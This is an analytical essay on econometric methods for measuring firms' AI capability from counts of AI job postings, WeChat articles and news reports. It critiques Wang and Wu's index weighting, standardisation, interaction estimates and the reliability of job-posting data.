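The methods give different results when two of three sources agree more with each other than with the third. In the invented stocks below, for example, WeChat articles and news reports correlate at 0.7, but job postings correlate with each at only 0.2. The z-scores are in brackets, and both indices are standardised.

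| Firm | AI job postings | AI WeChat articles | AI news reports | Sum of z-scores | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (−1.41) | 28 (0.71) | 5 (0) | −0.31 | 0 |
| B | 6 (−0.71) | 4 (−1.41) | 1 (−1.41) | −1.55 | −1.58 |
| C | 10 (0) | 12 (−0.71) | 7 (0.71) | 0 | 0 |
| D | 14 (0.71) | 36 (1.41) | 9 (1.41) | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| E | 18 (1.41) | 20 (0) | 3 (−0.71) | 0.31 | 0 |

The component gives job postings a weight of 1/3 and the other two sources 2/3 each. Firm E therefore scores 1/3 × 1.41 + 2/3 × 0 − 2/3 × 0.71, which is zero. Firm A also scores zero, although E has nine times as many AI postings. The sum of z-scores ranks E above A.

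Here the component explains 60 percent of the variance, more than when the correlations all equal 0.2, but that does not make it a better measure of capability. The calculation gives more weight to sources that correlate strongly with the others, whatever the reason. If WeChat articles and news reports rise together because both follow the company's press releases, the component will be weighted towards publicity. Wang and Wu do not publish their component's weights, the share of variance it explains or the correlations between the three sources, so a reader cannot tell whether their index resembles the case with equal correlations or the one in the table.

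### Signs of a trait or parts of it

Low correlations between the sources are a problem for a reflective index but not for a formative one. The items in a reflective index are all effects of one underlying trait, whereas the items in a formative index together make up the trait. A set of arithmetic questions is reflective, because skill at arithmetic improves the answers to all of them. A household's wealth is formative, because savings, house and pension add up to it, and a household can have plenty of one and none of another.

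Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, explained why the usual checks suit only reflective measures, whose items are all effects of one cause. Those items should correlate with each other, and dropping one of several good items loses some precision but leaves the meaning unchanged. When the items are instead parts of a whole, they need not correlate at all, and leaving one out changes what the index measures. For example, a measure of wealth should include pensions even if they have a low correlation with house values.

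Wang and Wu's index makes most sense as reflective, since a WeChat article can at best indicate a startup's AI ability, not create it. A principal component suits this view because it captures the variation the sources share. The view also makes the missing correlations important, because if the three sources are barely correlated, they are unlikely to be signs of one ability.

Lou and Wu's theory is closer to formative. They hold that three types of resource create the capability: tangible assets such as data and infrastructure, employees' skills, and intangible assets such as practices and knowledge that complement AI. Patents mainly represent the tangible and intangible assets, and job postings the skills. A drug company could have many AI patents and few AI staff, and this would not be a reason to doubt either measure. Zeng and colleagues' combination of attention, assets and talent also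 looks more like a list of parts, although it is debatable whether talking about AI in an annual report is part of being able to use it. They leave patents out because they use them to measure an industry's readiness for AI and do not want the two variables to overlap. This omission matters little if patents are just another sign of capability, but on Lou and Wu's theory it leaves part of the capability out of the index.

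Adding up the parts lets a surplus of one make up for a lack of another, which is a particular problem for AI. A company with a z-score of 2 for patents and −2 for skills gets the same total as a company that is average in both. Lou and Wu's own results suggest that a surplus often cannot make up for a lack. They found that the effect on drug discovery came mainly from employees who had both AI skills and knowledge of drug discovery, rather than from those who had AI skills alone. If capability depends on having the parts together, it may be better to multiply them, or to score a firm by its weakest part.

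### Whether the three sources deserve equal weight

Wang and Wu defend the single index with a statistical test. They put the three measures into their main regression separately and could not reject the hypothesis that all three have the same coefficient, meaning the same association with new products. If a job posting, an article and a news report predict new products equally well, combining them loses little information.

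But failing to reject equality does not show that the coefficients are equal. Suppose one source has a coefficient of 0.2 and another 0.8, each with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.42, so the usual test does not reject equality even though one estimate is four times the other. The estimates here could be this imprecise. For software companies, the combined index's coefficient is 1.02 with a standard error of 0.30, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. For makers of physical products, it runs from about 0.7 to 7.9. Wang and Wu do not report the three separate coefficients, so readers cannot tell whether they are close together or just imprecisely estimated.

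Even if the coefficients are equal, the finding supports a plain sum better than a principal component. The component's weights depend only on how the sources correlate with each other, not on how they relate to new products. In the invented table, it would give WeChat and news twice the weight of job postings whatever the regression coefficients were.

The index also depends on the units of the counts. Equal coefficients per mention would give one news report the same weight as one WeChat article, while equal coefficients per standard deviation would give each item from the rarer source more weight. Wang and Wu's appendix helps to choose between these. It relates each source to the number of AI patents a firm holds, using separate regressions with firm fixed effects on companies that have at least one patent. One more AI news report goes with 0.182 more AI patents, one more AI job posting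 with 0.079 and one more AI WeChat article with 0.037. One news report therefore goes with about as many additional patents as five WeChat articles, which is a reason not to add raw counts.

The sources look much more alike on the standardised scale. One standard deviation of the index corresponds to about 30 job postings, 50 WeChat articles and 15 news reports. Multiplying these amounts by their respective slopes gives 2.4, 1.8 and 2.7 patents. This comparison is rough and concerns patents rather than products, but it supports roughly equal weights after standardising better than a test that failed to find a difference.

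### Weights set by judgement

A researcher could also choose the weights that best predict an outcome such as new products. That index couldn't then be used to test whether AI capability leads to new products, because its weights were chosen to predict them. The remaining option is to decide the weights in advance.

The business intelligence firm Evident combines indicators into one index to rank banks. Its co-founder Alexandra Mousavizadeh had earlier built an AI index of countries, according to Fortune's *JPMorgan Chase tops first-of-its-kind ranking of A.I. progress in banking* (2023). The current edition of the bank ranking (Evident, 2026) scores 50 large banks on more than 70 indicators from public data, grouped under four headings. Talent counts for 45 percent of the score, Innovation for 30, Leadership for 15 and Transparency, which covers responsible AI, for 10.

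Evident's index uses some of the same sources as Wang and Wu's. *AI & Banking Progress Report* lists job descriptions among the evidence for Talent, and press releases and social media posts among the evidence for Leadership. Evident describes Leadership as how clearly a bank can communicate about AI and its returns, and Finextra's *Which banks are leading the AI adoption race in late 2025?* (2025) adds that it includes "positive positioning" of AI in reports and announcements. Evident's weights thus limit a bank's communications to 15 percent of its score, whereas publicity makes up two-thirds of an index that weights job postings, WeChat articles and news reports equally.

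Capital One's place in Evident's 2026 index depends heavily on the weights. It ranks first in both Talent and Innovation, so it would win under any weights that counted only those two. It comes second overall, behind JPMorganChase, because it is 40th in Leadership and 18th in Transparency. Evident's table gives ranks but not scores, though averaging the ranks gives a rough idea of how other weights would change the result. The average puts Capital One fourth with Evident's weights and 13th with equal weights.

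Readers can see fixed weights and recalculate the index if they disagree with them. Fixed weights also stay the same when a new year of data arrives, whereas the weights of a principal component can change. They suit a formative index, where each component's importance is part of the definition of what is measured. However, Evident (2024) says only that more than 50 experts in banking, technology and benchmarking contributed to the index, and expert advice is not evidence that Talent should count for 45 percent rather than 35.

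Even with fixed weights, an index can change what it measures if its indicators change. Evident's first ranking used 150 indicators, the 2024 edition 90 and the current one just over 70, so a bank's rise or fall since 2023 may partly reflect changes in what Evident counts. The ranking also generates AI publicity. When RBC came third, it issued a press release about its "AI maturity" (RBC, 2026), which a keyword search of the news would count as another AI mention.

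## Reading a one-standard-deviation change in the index

Wang and Wu's index has a mean of 0 across all 10,641 firm-years, and one point is one standard deviation. Wang and Wu translate one point into numbers of documents that mention AI: about 30 job postings, 50 WeChat articles and 15 news reports.

### Thirty postings, fifty articles and fifteen reports

A firm-year that scores one point higher than another has, on average, about 30 more AI postings, 50 more articles and 15 more news reports. These averages describe how the three sources typically rise together, but few real pairs of firm-years one point apart will match that mix.

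The index is a weighted sum of three terms, so 30 extra postings alone do not raise it by a point. If every pair of sources has the same correlation, the 30 postings, 50 articles and 15 reports each contribute a third of a point. A startup whose article and report counts stayed constant would then need 90 extra postings to gain a full point. The actual shares depend on the component's unpublished weights. The figures 30, 50 and 15 may instead be the standard deviations of the separate sources. Adding all three amounts at once would then raise the index by more than a point, for example by 1.46 if the correlations were all 0.2.

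The 30 postings are presumably a stock, like everything else in the index, rather than one year's advertising. With 15 percent written off each year, a startup with no earlier postings could reach a stock of 30 by advertising 30 AI jobs in one year, or about nine a year for four years. After that, it would need to advertise four or five a year to keep the stock at 30.

A point on the index also does not correspond to a fixed amount of ability. One startup may gain a point mainly by recruiting and another mainly by publishing articles. The same increase in the index may also reflect different gains in ability. A startup's first 30 AI postings may create its first AI team, while a rise from 300 to 330 probably changes much less.

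### A few firms far above the rest

| AI index | Software companies | Makers of physical products |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-years | 2,962 | 7,679 |
| Minimum | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Median | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| Mean | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maximum | 14.60 | 14.34 |

About a quarter of the startups never had an AI mention of any kind, so −0.96 must be the score of a firm-year with none. Half of all software firm-years score between −0.96 and −0.27, a range of 0.69, so one point is more than the distance from no AI mentions to the software median. The upper half of the sample spans almost 15 points.

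If mentions come in the usual proportions, a score of 0, the mean, corresponds to about 29 AI postings, 48 articles and 14 news reports. The median software firm-year has about 21, 35 and 10, and the highest has about 467, 778 and 233. A few very high scores pull the mean well above the median, so a one-standard-deviation increase from the mean describes a firm that already has more AI mentions than most and then more than doubles them.

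Extreme firm-years also have a large influence on the regression, because an observation's weight grows with the square of its distance from the mean. The software firm-year at 14.60 is 14.71 points from the mean, so it gets 216 times the weight of one that is a single point away. It alone supplies about 8 percent of the variation in the index among 2,962 software firm-years. Fixed effects and controls would change that share but not necessarily reduce it. Every startup begins without a stock of mentions, so this one's index probably rose through most of the scale while the firm was in the data, and a regression with firm fixed effects relies on such changes within firms.

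### The main estimates

For software companies, one more point on the index is associated with 1.02 more software copyrights the following year, or about 11 percent of the average of 9. Of these 1.02 copyrights, about 0.59 are for first releases, which the firm registers as version 1.0, and 0.43 are for later versions of existing software.

For makers of physical products, a one-point increase in the index goes with 4.32 more product trademarks, of which 2.49 are first releases and 1.83 are later versions. Wang and Wu call the total a 10 percent increase on an average of about 50 trademarks. However, these companies average 59.53 trademarks in the paper's summary statistics, which makes the increase about 7 percent. The figure of 50 is close to the average for software companies, 50.44, and may come from the wrong column.

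These associations are sizeable, but a one-standard-deviation change is large for most of the firms. If a startup places ten more AI postings and changes nothing else, its score rises by about 0.11 under equal weights. The software estimate then predicts about 0.11 more copyrights a year, or one extra every nine years, if the stock stays at its new level.

### Trimming and logarithms

Trimming the sample, which means removing the most extreme observations and running the regression again, can show how far extreme firms drive a result. Wang and Wu do something similar in an appendix. They divide the software firm-years at the median AI score and use coarsened exact matching, which sorts observations into broad groups by characteristics such as size and keeps only those with a counterpart in the other half. This drops about 200 software firm-years with extreme values, or 7 percent of the sample.

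The software coefficient then falls from 1.02 to 0.422. It is still clearly positive, with a standard error of 0.079, and Wang and Wu describe the results as consistent with the originals. This is true of the direction but not of the size, which falls by more than half. For physical products, matching removes only 2 percent of the firm-years and the coefficient falls from 4.32 to 3.506. (The heading of the table calls the outcome a logarithm, but a note below it calls it a number of products. The note must be right, since 3.506 on a logarithmic scale would mean about 33 times as many trademarks for each extra point.)

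Extreme firms may be the most informative companies in the data if they are the real leaders in AI, so removing them isn't automatically an improvement. For an ordinary software startup, though, 0.4 more copyrights per point is probably a better starting estimate than 1.

In another test, Wang and Wu replace the number of new products with the logarithm of that number plus one, which reduces the influence of large values without discarding any firms. The software coefficient is 0.092, an increase of about 10 percent per point. That is roughly one copyright at the average company, much as before. The coefficient for physical products is 0.033, or about 3 percent. At a company with 60 trademarks, this is about two more, less than half the original estimate of 4.32. The median number of trademarks in a year is 44, but the largest is 2,416, and the original estimate seems to be due in large part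 to companies with very many trademarks.

This test leaves the long tail of the AI index in place. A researcher cannot take the logarithm of the index, because more than half its values are negative, and would have to transform the counts of mentions before standardising them. The logarithm is also undefined for the many counts that are zero.

The usual remedy is to add 1 to every count first. A rise from no AI postings to one then counts as much as a rise from 49 to 99, since both double the count plus one. This may be reasonable if the first posting brings in the startup's first AI specialist, but not if it is a false match on a keyword. The choice of 1 is also arbitrary. With 0.1 instead, the first posting would count more than three times as much as the rise from 49 to 99.

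The problem is worse for sums of money. One of the three parts of the index in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* is the logarithm of a listed company's AI assets. It averages 19.1, which corresponds to about 200 million if the assets are in yuan. The 1st percentile is 0, the value a company with no AI assets would have if 1 were added before taking the logarithm. After standardising, such a company is 5.5 standard deviations below the mean, while one with a tenth of the typical amount is only 0.7 below. Recording the assets in millions of yuan before adding 1 would have shrunk the gap in the logarithm between no AI assets and the typical amount from 19.1 to about 5.3.

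It is often clearer to use separate variables for whether a firm has any AI mentions and, if it does, how many. For outcomes such as the number of new products, Poisson regression estimates percentage differences and handles zeros without an added constant. Zeng and colleagues use it for trademark counts.

### How much a firm's own score changes

Even without extreme values, one standard deviation of the whole sample can be a misleading unit of change, because it includes permanent differences between firms. Firm fixed effects remove those differences. Suppose one startup scores −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5 in three successive years and another scores 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The standard deviation of all six scores is 1.36, but it falls to 0.16 after subtracting each startup's own average. A fixed-effects regression uses only these smaller changes within firms, so multiplying its coefficient by 1.36 would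 describe a change about eight times larger than is typical for these startups.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results*, found that political scientists rarely take this into account. Of 54 articles in two leading journals that used fixed effects, only one reported the size of typical changes within units. One study they re-examined measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well newspaper markets match US congressional districts. It reported that going from 0 to 1 made people 28 percent more likely to recall their representative's name. Fixed effects reduced the standard deviation of the match from 0.286 to 0.068, and a change of 0.068 raised recall by only 1.9 percentage points.

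The same habit is common in research on companies. In *Economic Magnitudes Within Reason*, Liu and Winegar (2023) found that seven of 14 finance papers reported effects more than 50 percent larger than they would have been if calculated from the variation the regressions used. They also tested 14 common financial variables and found that the full-sample standard deviation was often two to three times the within-firm one. For 13 of these variables, fewer than one in ten year-to-year changes were as large as the full-sample standard deviation.

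Wang and Wu's summary statistics include only the full-sample standard deviation of their index. If the within-firm standard deviation is half as large, a typical change within a firm is associated with about 0.5 more software copyrights, and if it is a third as large, with about 0.34. The gap between the two standard deviations may be smaller for startups than for established companies, because a startup's stock of mentions begins at zero and can grow quickly, though year effects remove the part of that growth that all startups share. The data files for Wang and Wu's published article are available, so readers could calculate the within-firm figure by regressing the index on the firm and year effects and taking the standard deviation of the residuals, as recommended by Mummolo and Peterson and by Liu and Winegar.

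Small changes within a firm can also be noisier than the large differences between firms. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) finds that slow-changing country measures, such as income per person and a standard democracy score, are highly reliable for comparing countries but lose about half their signal once fixed effects leave only changes within countries. An AI index could behave the same way. A firm's rise from 12 to 15 AI postings could easily result from how the postings were worded, while wording is unlikely to explain the difference between a startup with 400 AI postings and one with none.

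### AI capability and the lean startup method

Wang and Wu's central claim is that AI works best together with the lean startup method, in which a company tests early versions of a product on customers and revises it. They measure use of the method with an index built in the same way as the AI index, from keywords such as "A/B testing" and "minimum viable product". To test the claim, they add the method index and its product with the AI index to the regression. For software companies the relevant part of the equation is

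new copyrights next year = −2.694 × AI + 0.998 × method + 1.791 × (AI × method) + other terms

The effect of one more point of AI now depends on the method score:

slope of AI = −2.694 + 1.791 × method

At the mean method score of 0, a one-point increase in AI goes with 2.694 fewer copyrights. At a method score of 1, one standard deviation above the mean, the slope is still negative, at −2.694 + 1.791 = −0.903. Wang and Wu write that at such firms a one-standard-deviation increase in AI goes with 1.8 more copyrights, a 20 percent increase. But 1.8 is the difference between the two slopes, not the gain from more AI at either kind of firm.

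The predicted numbers of copyrights, relative to a company with average scores on both indices, make this easier to follow:

| | AI score 0 | AI score 1 | Difference made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method score 0 | 0 | −2.694 | −2.694 |
| Method score 1 | 0.998 | 0.095 | −0.903 |

Wang and Wu add up all three coefficients in a footnote to show that raising both scores together has a positive effect. The sum, 0.095, is positive but small, about a tenth of a copyright against an average of 9. A company that raised only its method score would gain more, 0.998 copyrights.

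In the equation, AI has a positive slope only where the method score exceeds 2.694/1.791, or about 1.5. The median method score of software firm-years is −0.23, so the predicted effect of more AI is negative for well over half of them. For makers of physical products, the coefficients are −22.85 for AI, 5.887 for the method and 22.77 for the product of the two scores. At a method score of 1, one more point of AI goes with 0.08 fewer trademarks, practically no change, while raising both scores from 0 to 1 goes with 5.8 more.

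These calculations are consistent with the claim that AI and the method complement each other. That claim requires only that the slope of AI rise with the method score, and the coefficient of 1.791 is positive, with a standard error of 0.283. The software results do not support the statement that a startup one standard deviation above the mean in the method gains 1.8 copyrights from more AI. They also do not show that it loses 0.9, because that figure is the sum of two coefficients, and its uncertainty depends on how their errors are correlated, which the published table does not give.

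The size of the interaction also depends heavily on extreme firms, because multiplying two skewed indices produces an even more skewed one. A firm-year that scores 10 on both has a product 100 times that of a firm-year that scores 1 on both. Dropping the 200 or so extreme observations from the matched sample reduces the software coefficient on the product from 1.791 to 0.180. The slope of AI at a method score of 1 is then −0.550 + 0.180 = −0.370. The −0.550 term is not clearly different from zero (standard error 0.431).

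Firm fixed effects remove stable differences between firms from an ordinary coefficient, but *Interpreting Interactions in Linear Fixed-Effect Regression Models* shows that interaction estimates still mix changes within firms with differences between them. Suppose one startup always scores 2 on the method and another always scores 0, and both raise their AI score from 0 to 1. The product of the two scores rises from 0 to 2 at the first startup and stays at 0 at the second. The regression estimates the interaction by comparing the two startups' gains, although neither changed its method. If the first startup also has better managers, and better managers get more out of AI, the interaction coefficient may reflect their effect rather than the method's.

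### Comparing effects across samples, countries and years

An effect per standard deviation depends on both the effect of each mention and how widely mentions vary in the sample. Suppose that each extra AI job posting is associated with 0.03 more products in both China and Germany. If the standard deviation is 30 postings in the Chinese sample and 10 in the German one, the standardised effects are 0.9 and 0.3. This threefold difference arises only because the number of AI postings varies more among Chinese firms, so it doesn't show that they benefit more from AI.

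Extending the data by a few years has the same effect. If AI mentions became so common after 2020 that the standard deviation of every source doubled, Wang and Wu's software coefficient would rise from 1.02 to 2.04, although the effect of each mention stayed the same. Standardising each year separately would not help, because one point might then represent a few postings in 2012 and dozens in 2020. The content of the mentions also changes. In Ontario in 2026, 30 AI mentions could all come from notices about how an employer screens applicants.

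The size of "one unit" differs between studies. The AI capability index that Zeng and colleagues built for listed Chinese companies has a standard deviation of 0.626, so a one-unit change in it is about 1.6 standard deviations. Its coefficients would not be directly comparable with Wang and Wu's even if the samples and outcomes were the same.

The scale of the outcome also matters. Among Wang and Wu's startups, makers of physical products gain more than software companies in number of products (4.32 against 1.02), but less in percentage terms (7% against 11%) and in standard deviations of the outcome (0.06 against 0.12). It would therefore be unwise to use these coefficients to say which kind of company benefits more from AI.

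Comparing two variables in the same regression can also be misleading if one changes much more within firms than the other. Liu and Winegar compared how strongly company size and debt are related to profitability. Size appeared more than twice as important as debt when they used full-sample standard deviations, but about equally important when they used within-firm ones. A researcher who wants to know whether AI capability matters more than funding or headcount would need the within-firm standard deviation of each. Comparing AI effects between countries would also require the effect of a fixed number of mentions, which readers can calculate only if a study publishes the weights and standard deviations of its sources.

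## What AI job postings reveal about a firm

Suppose a delivery company needs twelve people with machine-learning skills to build software that predicts when parcels will arrive. It retrains four of its own analysts, brings in three people from a contractor and advertises the other five jobs, of which it fills three. The data company that collects online postings misses one advertisement and counts another twice, so it records five AI postings for the year. That count doesn't show whether the software works a year later or whether customers notice.

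A firm needs skills, advertises jobs, hires people, builds a working system and gets a result. The count of AI job postings measures only the advertising. In this case, it equals the number of jobs advertised only because two errors cancel out. It is half the number of people on the project, more than the number hired, and unrelated to whether the software works.

### AI vacancies in the United States, 2010 to 2018

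Acemoglu and colleagues reasoned that a workplace that adopts AI must recruit people to run it, so its job postings would show the adoption. They used postings that Burning Glass had gathered from about 40,000 company websites and job boards, and counted a posting as AI-related if it required any of 33 skills, such as image recognition or neural networks.

Their economic model contains the assumption that justifies this step:

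AI services = min(AI capital, in-house AI staff)

AI capital means the software and machines that a firm buys. In the formula, the firm's use of AI depends on whichever is scarcer, AI capital or AI staff. A firm with enough software for ten projects but enough staff for four can run only four. A firm that wants to do more with AI therefore eventually has to hire more AI staff.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared about a million establishments in 2010–12 and 2016–18. The association between an establishment's exposure to AI and the growth of its AI vacancies depends on the controls and on how exposure is measured. On one index, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with 16 percent more AI vacancies without controls, 9 percent more among establishments of similar size in the same area and industry, and 17 percent more among establishments of the same firm. On a second index,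 the increase is 7 percent without controls and almost zero after adjusting for sales and administrative jobs.

The comparison within firms helps in judging postings as a proxy for AI capability. A firm's establishments share a publicity department and probably much of their standard wording, so a general wish to look modern doesn't explain why the firm's AI vacancies grew most at the sites where AI could do more of the work. But firms may simply place their AI teams in offices that already employ many professionals.

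The more exposed establishments also cut their other hiring, mainly between 2014 and 2018. By contrast, Babina and colleagues found that companies that invested in AI employed more people. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they measured exposure to AI, while Babina and colleagues measured observed adoption.

### How well postings agree with résumés

Babina and colleagues took the 67 skills that scored highest in about 180 million job postings and searched résumés for them, checking job titles and descriptions as well as patents, publications and awards from about the same time. They could then compare the AI share of each listed company's employees with that of its postings.

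In 2018, 0.8 percent of listed companies' job postings were for AI jobs, but only 0.29 percent of their employees held such jobs, based on résumés. The share in postings is naturally higher while AI teams are growing, because postings describe the newest jobs while résumés cover the whole workforce. Unfilled vacancies would widen the gap.

For individual companies, the agreement between the two sources is weaker than the study's phrase "highly correlated" suggests. Babina and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the companies in the two sources. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship.

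| Correlation between postings and résumés | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI jobs | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| AI share of jobs | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Number of AI jobs, with controls | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AI share of jobs, with controls | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The correlations are higher with controls for company characteristics such as size, industry and location, but this may be partly an artefact. Many companies probably had no AI jobs in either source. If Babina and colleagues removed the effect of the controls by regression, as is usual, the residual for such a company is zero minus the regression's prediction. The predictions for both sources use the same company characteristics, so the two sets of residuals could be correlated across these companies even though neither source contains any AI jobs for them. The raw correlations, which are moderate, are therefore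 the safer guide.

Even perfect data would not produce a correlation of 1, because a company that built its AI team in 2012 and kept it has AI employees in 2018 but may have no AI postings that year. Wang and Wu's stock of past postings is more like a headcount, so it might agree better with résumés than a single year's postings do. Résumés also contain errors, because employees write them and may add fashionable terms. People also update them late, which is why Babina and colleagues stopped at 2018 although their database dates from July 2021.

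### What one standard deviation of AI investment predicts

In their main test, Babina and colleagues followed 1,052 listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, using résumés to measure the AI share of each company's employees. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 19.5 percent more growth in sales (about 2 percent a year), 18.1 percent more in employment and 22.3 percent more in market value. The results were similar when they used job postings instead of résumés, which is good evidence that postings contain some of the same information.

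Few companies changed that much. The median listed company's AI share didn't rise, and at the 90th percentile it rose by only 0.35 percentage points. The association also depends on company size. With controls, the association with sales was 20.4 percent among the third of companies with the most employees in 2010, and practically zero among the third with the fewest. Most startups are smaller still, so the average result is a poor guide to what AI hiring does for them.

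Growth might cause AI hiring, since a company with rising sales can afford specialists. Babina and colleagues found no sign that the companies investing in AI had been growing faster beforehand. They also used an instrumental variable, which should affect growth only by changing AI investment. The variable was based on companies' past recruiting from universities strong in AI research, which made it easier to hire AI graduates later. Companies whose past recruiting predicted more AI investment also tended to grow faster.

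Babina and colleagues warn that companies probably have to invest in other parts of product development too, so these figures are not the return on hiring a few specialists alone. The specialists were also part of a wider change in whom these companies employed. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI share went with half a year more of required education in a company's postings and a 7.2 percent decline in the share of workers without a college education.

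Who has the AI skills may matter as much as how many people have them. In a preliminary analysis, Alekseeva and colleagues found that demand for AI skills in managers' postings was associated with growth in sales and market value, while such demand in IT specialists' postings had no robust association with company outcomes. One possible reason is that a technically sound system achieves little unless a manager changes how the company works. An index that counts every AI posting equally misses this difference.

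Babina and colleagues found that AI investment was associated with more trademarks and product patents, but not with higher sales per worker. This fits Wang and Wu's choice to study new products, but gives little support for using AI postings as a sign of efficiency.

### Postings that lead to no hire

Employers sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, for example to collect applications for later. Job seekers call these ghost jobs. *Arizona senator warns 'ghost jobs' are warping labor data* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked two federal agencies to investigate them, and cites a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of employers admitted to advertising at least one within a year. That figure doesn't show what share of postings are ghost jobs, because an employer with one ghost job among 500 postings counts the same as an employer whose postings are all ghost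 jobs.

The same article compares 7.6 million US openings in April with 5.1 million hires and concludes that about one in three advertised positions led to no hire. The conclusion doesn't follow, because openings are counted at the end of the month, while hires are counted over the whole month. Suppose a company fills ten jobs every month and each stays open for six weeks. About 15 jobs are then open on any day, and the same calculation would show a third of them going unfilled, although the company fills every one.

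Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, made a more direct estimate from about 269,000 reviews of job interviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate employers. A keyword search found signs of a ghost job in 1.6 percent of the reviews, and a trained classifier found them in 21 percent. Ng prefers the second figure, partly because it is closer to an industry expert's estimate that half of postings lead to no hire. But a posting can also lead to no hire when the employer did intend to fill the job.

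The classifier learned from 2,000 reviews that ChatGPT had labelled. The data do not show whether the employer hired someone. The classifier marked 74.8 percent of negative interview experiences as signs of a ghost job, so it may partly be detecting bad interviews. Ng concedes that some of the employers may have chosen a better candidate, but notes that many people who apply for ghost jobs never write a review. The 21 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate, and Ng calls it "up to 21%".

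Many unfilled postings have innocent explanations. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, some real jobs take a long time to fill, and others go to internal candidates. Recruiters also forget to take advertisements down. Mueller, Osterwalder and Zweimueller found in *Hiring Difficulties, Recruitment Intensity, and the Dynamics of Vacancy* (2023), a paper presented to the American Economic Association, that about 20 percent of the vacancies that closed in Austria did so without a hire.

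Unfilled vacancies distort an index based on posting counts only when the failure rate differs between firms. If every startup failed to fill a fifth of its AI vacancies, standardising the counts would remove the error completely. But a startup that fills 18 of 20 AI vacancies has hired more specialists than one that fills 12 of 40, even though its posting count is half as large.

Ng found more signs of ghost jobs in skilled work than in unskilled work, and high rates in software and internet companies. AI jobs are mostly skilled, and many are at such companies, so the rate of ghost jobs among them could well be above average, though Ng gives no separate figure.

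### Duplicates, agencies and missing vacancies

Burning Glass removed duplicates when an employer placed one advertisement on several job boards. Duplicates are harder to remove for remote jobs. LMIontheWeb's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* notes that an employer may advertise a single software engineering job in dozens of American states. A company that recruits remotely could then appear to be building a large AI team when it wants to hire one person.

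Postings can also list the wrong employer or none at all. Only about 65 percent of the postings that Babina and colleagues used named the employer, and most of the rest came from recruiting websites that hide the name. If a startup recruits through such a site, its AI vacancies there are not counted as its own. If a staffing agency advertises the vacancies under its own name, they are counted as the agency's. *Organizational Technology Ladders* drops all postings by staffing companies, which keeps the agencies from being counted as AI employers but does not reassign the vacancies to the firms that are hiring.

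Estimates of how many vacancies appear online vary widely. At an American Economic Association session, Dalton, Kahn and Mueller reported that the number of Burning Glass postings rose from 22 percent of new US job openings in 2007 to 49 percent in 2020. Babina and colleagues estimated coverage at 60 to 70 percent. Lightcast, which Burning Glass became part of, reports an average of 99.1 percent of the jobs in the official survey since 2013. Such a ratio of totals can be close to 100 percent even if many real vacancies are missing, because postings for jobs that are no longer available can make up the difference.

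The growth that Dalton and colleagues found complicates comparisons over time. An employer that hired the same number of people every year but moved its advertisements from newspapers to websites would seem to have started hiring. Year effects do not remove this error if some firms moved online earlier than others.

Dalton and colleagues also found that establishments with at least one online posting in a month had about 2.5 new openings on average, and that openings per posting rose sharply with establishment growth. A fast-growing startup, for example, may recruit six engineers through one advertisement for "machine-learning engineers". Posting counts therefore probably understate hiring by the most at the firms that hire fastest.

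Coverage differs by occupation too. According to LMIontheWeb, computing jobs made up 7 percent of the expired postings in one large American collection in 2025, but only 4 percent of the job changes that workers reported. Construction jobs made up 2 percent of postings and 6 percent of job changes, because builders often recruit informally. *How well do online job postings match national sources* checks Lightcast's data against official vacancy figures in four English-speaking countries and also finds a much better match by region than by occupation or industry. Comparing AI postings at software and construction companies will therefore tend to exaggerate the difference between them. Comparing each company with itself over time avoids most of this error, as long as its recruiting habits stay the same.

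### AI skills that a firm gains without advertising

Many firms that adopt AI train their existing staff. When a bank teaches ten statisticians to build neural networks, it gains an AI team without posting a job. The statisticians may eventually add the new skills to their résumés. Résumés also show staff who joined through an acquisition, and postings do not. Babina and colleagues cite an industry estimate that acquisitions account for about 10 percent of firms' AI investment. That figure is an average, and postings miss far more at the few companies that buy a whole AI startup.

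An established team is harder still to detect. A company that has 50 AI specialists and loses a tenth of them each year has to advertise about five jobs a year to replace them. A company with no specialists that wants to hire its first five advertises the same number, so the two have equal counts for that year. If the first company loses nobody, it may post no jobs and score lower than the second. Adding up past postings, as Wang and Wu do, reduces this error, provided the data go back far enough to include the original hiring.

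Job postings miss AI that a firm outsources or buys as software, because the firm meets its need without recruiting anyone. Babina and colleagues added outside AI software to their measure by searching résumés for about a hundred products, including IBM Watson and Salesforce Einstein. In an early version of their analysis, this changed the coefficient for sales only from 0.203 to 0.228. The search finds only products that employees mention on their résumés. A consultant who installs Watson probably mentions it, but a clerk whose invoicing software contains a prediction model may not even know the model is there.

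### What generative AI changed

Firms can subscribe to capable AI models, so their everyday use of AI no longer depends on how many specialists they employ. Employers also now mention AI in advertisements for jobs that involve no specialist skill. A count of AI postings therefore includes many such jobs and misses many firms that use AI every day.

Indeed Hiring Lab counts a firm as an AI adopter if it has at least one job posting that mentions AI. By this measure, adoption rose from about 2 percent of US firms in 2018 to 5.7 percent in November 2025, and about half of the increase came after the start of 2024. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey, found about three times as many firms using AI that winter.

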